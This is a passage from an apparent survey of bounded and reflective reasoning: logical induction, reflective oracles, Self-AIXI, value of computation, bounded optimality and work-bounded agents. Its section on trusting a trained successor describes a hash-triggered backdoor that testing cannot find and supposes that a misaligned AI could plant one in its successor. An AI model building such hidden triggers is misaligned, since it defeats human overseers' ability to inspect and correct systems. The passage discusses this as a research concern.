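Their *self-trust theorem* is closer to the reflection principle. Roughly, it states that a sentence's current price, on the supposition that its later price will be above p, is at least p. For example, an inductor that now prices a sentence at 0.3 will still price it at 0.95 or more on the supposition that its later price will be above 0.95, up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

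The exact statement replaces "above p" with a weight w that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price rises from p to p + δ:

$$\mathbf{E}_n[\varphi_n\cdot w]\;\gtrsim\;p\cdot\mathbf{E}_n[w].$$

Here φ_n counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes as n grows."

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let φ_n be "my price for this sentence on day f(n) is below one half", and suppose the inductor considers later prices of 0.4999 and 0.5001 equally likely. The sentence is true if the price is 0.4999 and false if it is 0.5001.

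| Condition on the later price | Weight at 0.4999 | Weight at 0.5001 | Probability of the sentence given the condition | Minimum that self-trust requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp: at least 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blurred: weight rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.49 |

Given that the later price is at least 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor is right not to defer to that price. Given only that the later price is very close to 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.5. It therefore defers to its later prices in general but can expect to do better than them on a paradox about those prices.

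This result gives the mathematician with the overnight program a limited reason to defer. Like the other theorems about logical inductors, it holds only asymptotically and for lists of sentences that can be generated efficiently, so it guarantees nothing about any particular sentence on a given day. It also applies only to the probabilities that the same inductor later assigns, not to those of a redesigned program.

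Logical induction's self-trust theorem also doesn't extend to actions. Suppose a program will sell a house if it later assigns a probability above 0.9 to "this house will lose value". The theorem supports treating that probability as a good reason to expect a loss. It doesn't show that selling is the right response, or that the later program will still pursue the same goals. An agent deciding whether to approve a successor needs to know both, so logical induction alone doesn't solve the successor problem.

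### Two AIXIs in one world

AIXI does choose actions, and its formula contains a simple form of self-trust. It plans by taking the maximum at each future step, which assumes that it will choose the best action when the time comes. But AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because its hypotheses only cover environments that a program can compute or approximate from below, and its own policy is harder to compute than those environments. When two AIXIs interact, each is part of the other's environment, so neither gives any weight to its true environment, and the usual convergence theorems don't guarantee that either will learn to predict the other.

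In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game, each of whom chooses the best response to their beliefs about the others. They showed that if every player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, the players learn to predict one another, and their play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. They called this condition on the priors a *grain of truth*. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

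Some small classes have this property. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let strategy g_t cooperate until round t and defect afterwards, but defect forever as soon as anyone else defects. A player who is confident that the opponent is playing g₁₀ does best by playing g₉, which defects one round earlier and is also in the class. But this solution works for only one known game.

Enlarging the class to include the missing strategies doesn't solve the problem. In Meulemans and colleagues' two-player example, player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's best strategy to one that may then be missing from player 1's hypotheses. Adding that one changes player 1's best strategy, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the best responses it gives rise to.

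### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which make such a fixed point possible. A reflective oracle answers questions about randomised programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" If T always halts, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below, and may answer at random when it is exactly p. If T sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the probability of not halting between the possible outputs, so every program defines a proper probability measure.

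A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that value the oracle may answer at random. The logical inductor handles Q_n similarly, by moving its price to the threshold.

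A reflective oracle also allows a predictor to belong to the class it dominates. With an oracle whose answers are fixed, Putnam's argument still applies. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a predictor ξ that uses a reflective oracle and dominates every predictor that does. Suppose a program uses the oracle at each step to check whether ξ gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Whenever ξ's probability is not exactly 1/2, ξ loses more than one bit, while the program, as a predictor of its own output, loses nothing. But the program has some weight 2^(−c) in ξ, so ξ's expected extra loss is at most c bits, and on average this happens fewer than c times. On all other steps, ξ gives each symbol probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle can answer at random.

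Kusum also shows what a predictor gains when its hypotheses can use its own forecasts. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's M can fail to learn this pattern. With a reflective oracle, we can define a hypothesis that predicts the repeated bits with certainty and copies ξ's forecasts for the others. ξ and this hypothesis have the same loss on the other bits, so if the hypothesis has weight 2^(−50), ξ's total loss on the repeated bits is at most 50 bits.

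The same pattern appears in Wyeth and Hutter's example of an environment that returns the bit the agent just played. A joint model of actions and percepts can fail there. Wyeth and Hutter found that Solomonoff normalisation fixes this for every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, but they doubt it does so for random ones. Kusum proves that with a reflective oracle, convergence holds for random patterns too.

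### Solutions that programs can approach in the limit

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Their class consists of every strategy that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. It contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Bayesian players whose priors dominate this class come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game they know. If they don't know the game, Bayes-optimal players may explore too little, but players who use Thompson sampling still converge. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so some of these strategies are too.

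In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Bayesian players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time, although Bayesian decision theory doesn't require them to randomise.

Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out such results. John Nachbar proved that if the players' class of strategies meets certain conditions, they can't always both learn to predict each other and have good responses available. One condition is that for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic one always picks actions to which the randomised strategy gives a substantial probability. The reflective class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the tth program on a list would do and then does the opposite.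 Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually picks an action that this strategy never takes in that round.

The theorem also requires all players to use the same reflective oracle, which is a strong assumption. Different oracles can divide missing probability differently, and every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, so players with different oracles could fall outside each other's classes. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for separate players, but more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

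### Agents that predict their own choices

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is such an agent. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its future actions with a mixture of policies ζ, much as it predicts percepts with a mixture of environments ξ. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that ζ describes its later behavior:

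$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a V_\xi^{\zeta}(h,a).$$

This replaces a long search through possible plans with a prediction and a single choice, but the agent must then learn to trust its later choices. Suppose that staying in a room gives a reward of 0.4. The agent knows that behind a door are a blue button that gives 1 and a red button that gives 0. If ζ predicts that the agent would press red with probability 0.8, the expected reward for going through the door is only 0.2, so the agent stays. If it went through, it would compare the buttons and press blue, but because it stays, it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model. AIXI, with the same knowledge of the buttons, would go through the door.

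The original argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI required two conditions, one that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to its own class of policies and another on its behavior in situations it doesn't reach. Wyeth and colleagues satisfy the first condition with a reflective oracle but leave the second open. Kim and Lee make the second unnecessary by having the agent act at random on a small fraction of steps. In the example, the agent would sometimes walk through the door, observe that it presses blue, and revise its beliefs about its own behavior. This agent is eventually within any chosen ε of optimal, provided its hypotheses include the truth about its environment and its own behavior.

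The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues also treat their own actions as evidence about the rest of the world. A program describing two similar agents can reuse code, so it is shorter than one describing two unrelated agents. A prior that favors short programs therefore favors worlds with similar agents, and what an agent learns about itself changes what it expects of others. To give these agents a grain of truth, the researchers construct an alternative to reflective oracles, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict universes containing agents that use it.

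Such agents provably converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds approximately optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This guarantee is limited because those beliefs need to be accurate only about the histories that actually occur. An agent could remain wrong about an action it never takes, as in the example with the door.

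All these agents also have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the main limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement. Reflective oracles show how reasoners can model their equals. But an agent with such an oracle has no use for a faster successor, so the oracles do not show how a slow reasoner should judge a faster one.

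### Trusting a trained successor

The successor problem comes from picturing AI as an agent that can read its own code and rewrites it to become more capable. Such an agent would choose every computation in its successor without being able to predict the results, so it would need a theory of when to trust computations it can't carry out itself. Some researchers now argue that this uncertainty isn't the obstacle to trusting a trained neural network. An AI doing the engineering, if it were itself a network with trillions of unreadable parameters, would probably train a successor instead of editing its own code, and would then face the same problem as human developers.

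In one analogy, developers are like a neuroscientist who records every neuron in someone's brain and tries to predict the person's next word. If her best model is too slow to use on all the data, she has to work with a summary, which leaves her in much the same position as if her sensors had recorded only the summary. Similarly, developers can run a network on any particular input, but they don't know which inputs it will receive. Both can treat their uncertainty as ordinary scientific uncertainty and reduce it by experiment. On this view, if people can align the first AI engineer that surpasses them, it should be able to align its successor by similar means. The argument doesn't show how to align the first one.

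One reply is that defining the goal may require a theory of bounded reasoning. If an assistant should do what its user would want after thinking longer, someone has to specify which later conclusions count as improvements on the user's present views. People who doubt that computational uncertainty is important have some sympathy for this point, but they think it is harder to make a system pursue any chosen goal at all than to define one.

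A stronger reply is that experiments can miss behavior that is computationally hard to find. Suppose a network behaves well except on inputs with one particular 256-bit hash. If the hash function behaves like a random one, a tester who tried a billion random inputs per second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in 10^50 of finding such an input. Someone who first picked an input and then used its hash could trigger the bad behavior at any time. Better sensors wouldn't help the tester, because the tester can already read every parameter.

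Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger by accident, so the comparison with the neuroscientist works fairly well for networks that people train. It is less convincing for later generations, because a misaligned AI could deliberately build a trigger into its successor that human overseers had no practical way to find.

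## When thinking itself has a cost

The resource limits so far have been fixed budgets. A time-limited mixture or AIXItl can use every step it is allowed and gains nothing by stopping early. For real reasoners, each step usually uses electricity, incurs fees or means missing opportunities, so they also have to decide how much thinking is worthwhile. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace both approaches back to game theory, where Ariel Rubinstein charged players for computation and Abraham Neyman capped it.

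### A bet on a digit of π

Suppose a bet pays 10 for correctly saying whether a distant digit of π is odd or even, and nothing for a wrong answer. A guess is right half the time, so guessing is worth 5 on average. Calculating the digit guarantees the 10, but the cost of the calculation has to be subtracted. If calculating costs 3, it nets 7, which is better than guessing. If it costs 6, it nets only 4, so the best agent guesses even though it could have worked out the answer.

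A logically omniscient Bayesian never faces this choice, because it already knows the digit. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe an agent that does face it. The agent chooses a program, and its utility depends on the program's answer and complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or the difficulty of finding the program. To represent doubt about a digit or a running time, they let the agent consider states in which mathematical facts are different, much like logicians' impossible worlds.

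I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision is still true, but it doesn't apply when thinking takes effort, because even free evidence has to be read. The possible gain is also limited, since knowing the answer to a bet that pays 10 is worth at most 5 if a guess is already worth 5. In an example from Halpern and Pass, an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden bit and can first read a series of noisy signals about it. Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time and reading it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01. An agent that fixes the number of signals in advance does best by reading seven, for an average net payoff of about 0.90.

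Two such agents can be given the same series of signals and reach opposite conclusions. If the early signals favor 0, an agent that already leaned towards 0 may become confident enough to stop reading. Another that leaned towards 1 keeps reading, finds stronger signals for 1 later in the series, and concludes 1.

The usual formula for the value of information can also give too low a value. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits give the agent no information about the secret, so the formula gives them a value of zero. But people would pay to learn them, because they reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million.

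A cost of thinking also makes an agent's beliefs depend on the stakes, even when its evidence is the same. AIXI's predictions do not depend on the size of the rewards, because it works out what is likely before it decides what to do. In the bet on π, suppose calculating the answer costs 6. If the prize is 10, calculating leaves 4 and guessing is worth 5, so the agent should keep a credence of 1/2. If the prize is 100, calculating leaves 94 and guessing is worth 50, so the agent should calculate the answer.

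When computation has a cost, agents also can't be ranked by their choices alone. Suppose the digit is even, and one program calculates this at a cost of 6 while another has the answer stored. Both answer "even", so they have the same policy in this bet, and any score that depends only on the policy, such as Legg-Hutter intelligence, is the same for both. But after costs, the first program ends up with 4 and the second with 10.

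### Deciding how long to think

In 1971 Good proposed Type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, find this hard to make precise. On their reading, a Type II agent must do at least as well as it would have with any other combination of deliberation and action. In the bet on π, the best combination is to name the correct parity without deliberating, which earns the full 10, but an agent could reliably select it only if it already knew the digit.

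Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more usable rule in 1991. They treated each possible computation as an action that changes the agent's beliefs from b to b′. If the agent acts immediately afterwards, the *value of computation* c is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbf{E}\big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under beliefs b. The agent performs the computation with the highest value and acts when none has a positive value. In the bet on π, the value is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 at the lower cost and 10 − 5 − 6 = −1 at the higher one. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

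This formula accounts only for the next computation. Suppose the calculation that costs 3 has two halves, each costing 1.5, and the first half alone reveals nothing about the parity. Its one-step value is then −1.5, so the agent never starts, although the whole calculation is worth 2. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the full definition, which avoids this mistake by assuming that the agent continues optimally after each computation. But that value is intractable in general, and *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) lists the one-step value among the approximations that researchers use instead.

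Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. Suppose calculating a digit reduces the payoff by 3 for half of all digits and by 6 for the other half. An agent that calculates every digit earns 5.5 on average. If it knew each digit's reduction in advance, it would calculate those with the smaller reduction and guess the others, earning 6 on average. Finding out the reduction is therefore worth up to 0.5. To know whether finding out would reduce the payoff by less than that, the agent needs another estimate, which also takes time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the general pattern, in which optimal reasoning at one level requires a reasoner that uses even more computation at the level above.

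The estimates also need probabilities for the results of unfinished calculations. Good called such time-limited estimates dynamic probabilities, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Russell and Wefald's remark that they cannot obey the standard axioms of probability. It notes that Halpern and Pass nevertheless use ordinary probabilities for unfinished calculations. Their *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that calculating these probabilities may also take a lot of computation.

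Dividing hours of thinking well is hard even with perfect forecasts of what each hour will achieve. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it should spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5. One more hour changes the whole plan, because the company should then spend all six on the third city and save 4.

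Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete. It becomes easy if each additional hour spent on a city helps less than the one before, but that condition fails for the many algorithms that need a long set-up before they produce any improvement. When the results of thinking are uncertain, even choosing the first step can be NP-hard. Choosing which tests to run to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory.

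### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by choosing a program once, before it runs, instead of choosing a deliberation for each decision. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine M and a set of environments **E** if it achieves

$$\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),$$

where L_M contains every program that M can run and V is the average utility of what actually happens, including the effects of any delay. If the program spends time deciding how long to think, V already includes that time.

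In the example with two kinds of digits, suppose a quick look at a digit's position reveals the cost of calculating it, and that looking costs 0.1. A program that always looks, then calculates only the low-cost digits, averages 5.9. The program doesn't have to calculate whether looking is worthwhile, because its designer has already decided that.

This restores a standard that some program can meet, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must be the best. Russell and Subramanian also identify the best program in simple cases, where an agent is built from a list of procedures with known running times and average rewards. If each second of running time reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest average reward after that reduction, which is the calculation in the bet on π. If there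 is a known deadline, the best program is the procedure with the highest average reward among those that finish in time.

When the deadline is unpredictable, running several procedures in turn can be better than running a single one. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must use the best answer it has when the deadline arrives. A 7-second procedure of quality 0.7 finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so it averages 0.21. Running a 2-second procedure of quality 0.2 and then a 5-second procedure of quality 0.5 averages 0.25. This approach was tested in a simulated mail sorter, where each letter had to be read before the next one arrived. At the most productive speed, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

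Finding the best program can be intractable. Eight megabytes of memory can hold about 10^(20,000,000) different programs, far too many to test. Even ordering a short list of procedures can be hard. Russell and Subramanian cite John Binder's proof that any method of ordering them needs exponentially many questions in the worst case if the designer can learn about the deadline only by asking for its probability at one time after another. But they give efficient methods for some common kinds of deadline and show that the procedures can be learned from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the true value, the assembled program is within 0.04 of the optimum.

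Less obviously, the definition assumes a designer who knows the answers. If the only task is naming the parity of one particular digit, the bounded-optimal program prints the correct answer immediately and earns 10. The definition becomes informative only when there are too many possible questions for a program to store all the answers. Even then, someone has to know how well each program would do. MacFie openly accepts this and assumes an analyst with unlimited computing power to avoid a regress.

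### A faster machine in place of an exact optimum

Because exact optimality is so demanding, Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker version. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n).$$

Here V* is the worst result in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. The program may therefore do worse than its rivals on equal hardware, as long as a fixed speed-up makes up for it. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm, one whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, is a special case.

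Under this definition, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. It runs a good program for a 1-second deadline, then good programs for deadlines of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. As in Hutter's fastest algorithm, the repeated doubling slows the program by at most a factor of 4, so on a machine four times as fast it has an equally good answer by the time any other program does. If the programs in the series are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the factor of 4 is multiplied by their own constants. The theorem also requires a signal to stop, which can be a warning when the deadline arrives or a target quality that the designer supplies.

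The constant k matters a great deal when thinking costs money. Suppose the reward for the correct digit of π is 10, and an asymptotically optimal program takes four times as long as the best one to calculate it. On a machine four times as fast, the calculation would cost 3, leaving 7. On the actual machine it costs 12, for a net loss of 2, which is worse than guessing.

### Bounded inductive rationality

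Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give up on finding the best program in advance and ask what an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. In each round t the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward as e_t, and then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward h_t for it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

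- **No overestimation.** The average of e_t − r_t has a limit of at most zero, in the sense that it eventually stays below any positive number.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the sum of r_t − h_t must fall without limit along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

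Suppose each round offers either a known payment x_t or a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π, new each round, is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly x_t. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate can fall below x_t only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for 0.499 and other promises closer to 1/2, so in the limit the estimate must be at least the larger of x_t and 1/2. Because the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average, which requires taking the bet when x_t is below 1/2 and the payment when x_t is above 1/2. The agent can ignore a hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the bet, because its tests earn about 0.4 less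 than promised on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with little wealth can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

The theory guarantees that if a program can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a given amount, the agent eventually averages at least that amount. The agent therefore can't lose money to a Dutch book indefinitely when it could have declined to bet. It also learns to value options with unpredictable payoffs at their average.

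These guarantees hold even when the environment predicts the agent. In one of the paper's examples, option A pays 1/2, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that chooses deterministically runs into a contradiction, because the option it knows it will take is always worth less than the other. A BRIA learns to take A almost always, because B has paid nothing whenever the agent chose it. The criterion counts only rewards the agent receives, so B's missed payoff doesn't count against the agent.

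Two BRIAs can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only the current round. But the theorem allows nearly any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could secure alone, so it doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

As with logical inductors, the guarantees hold only in the limit. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the ith hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. If established hypotheses keep bidding 0.5, the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to accumulate enough for its first test. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) reduces this to about 660 rounds, but raises the bound on average overestimation over the first million rounds from about 0.00002 to 0.003.

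The agent also needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no BRIA can run within the same time limit as the class of hypotheses it covers. The criterion does not count this time against the agent. A BRIA could learn that paying 3 for the digit is better than guessing, but only if the calculation were one of its options.

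Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) with bounded optimality, which sets a standard for a particular machine but generally gives no way to build the agent. BRIAs are easy to construct in principle, but they may behave badly for any finite length of time.

### Work that pays off later

Because a BRIA considers only the current reward, it has no reason to spend 100 on a table of digits that would make later bets cheaper. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) studies agents for which such investments matter. A *work-bounded agent* has limited computation and a memory that can hold programs, data and unfinished calculations. Its work includes reading observations, updating beliefs, choosing what to compute and storing the results. AIXI's definition accounts for none of this. An environment with a short program may still take a lot of work to predict,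 but AIXI has no reason to save the results because it has unlimited computation and can always repeat the work.

Sunehag compares agents by their *grasp*, the levels of performance they can reach at each work budget when they receive the same amount of outside help. This distinguishes between two agents that give the same answers with different amounts of work. It doesn't always rank one agent above the other, since one chess program may play better with a second per move and another with an hour.

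Outside help and work can partly replace each other. In the safe example, each binary digit the agent learns halves the number of combinations left to try. An agent that can try a million combinations needs about 20 of the 40 digits, while an agent that can try only a thousand needs about 30. Sunehag calls the smallest amount of help that suffices within a given budget the task's *work-bounded complexity*. It depends on the agent's stored knowledge and methods, unlike the length of the shortest program for the answer.

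To decide whether to build something for later use, Sunehag compares complete plans over a series of tasks, adding up the costs of information, construction, everyday work and storage. A tool that saves Δ per task and costs κ per task to keep is worth its initial cost C after H tasks if

$$H(\Delta-\kappa)>C.$$

Suppose calculating a digit costs 6, while a table costs 100 to build, 0.5 to consult and 0.1 per bet to maintain. For an agent that must always answer correctly, the table saves 5.4 per bet and recovers its building cost after 19 bets. An agent that is allowed to guess should instead compare the table with guessing. The table's advantage is then 4.4 per bet, and recovering the building cost takes 23 bets.

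Maintaining the table can be worthwhile even when the agent could rebuild it. If an unmaintained table has a 1% chance of being lost before each bet, rebuilding it costs 1 per bet on average, ten times as much as maintaining it. But if the agent needs the table only on bets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total saving grows logarithmically with the number of bets while the total cost of maintenance grows linearly, so maintaining the table forever eventually costs more than it saves.

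Sunehag's comparison includes the work of deciding what to build, which one-step estimates of the value of computation often leave out. But like bounded optimality, it ranks plans from outside the agent and does not give the agent a way to find the best one with little computation. Sunehag describes a search that tries every routine up to a fixed length on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work. The candidates include using no stored routine, so the chosen option never needs more total work on those tasks than the original method. However, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length limit, and a routine that saves work on the training tasks may not help with later ones.
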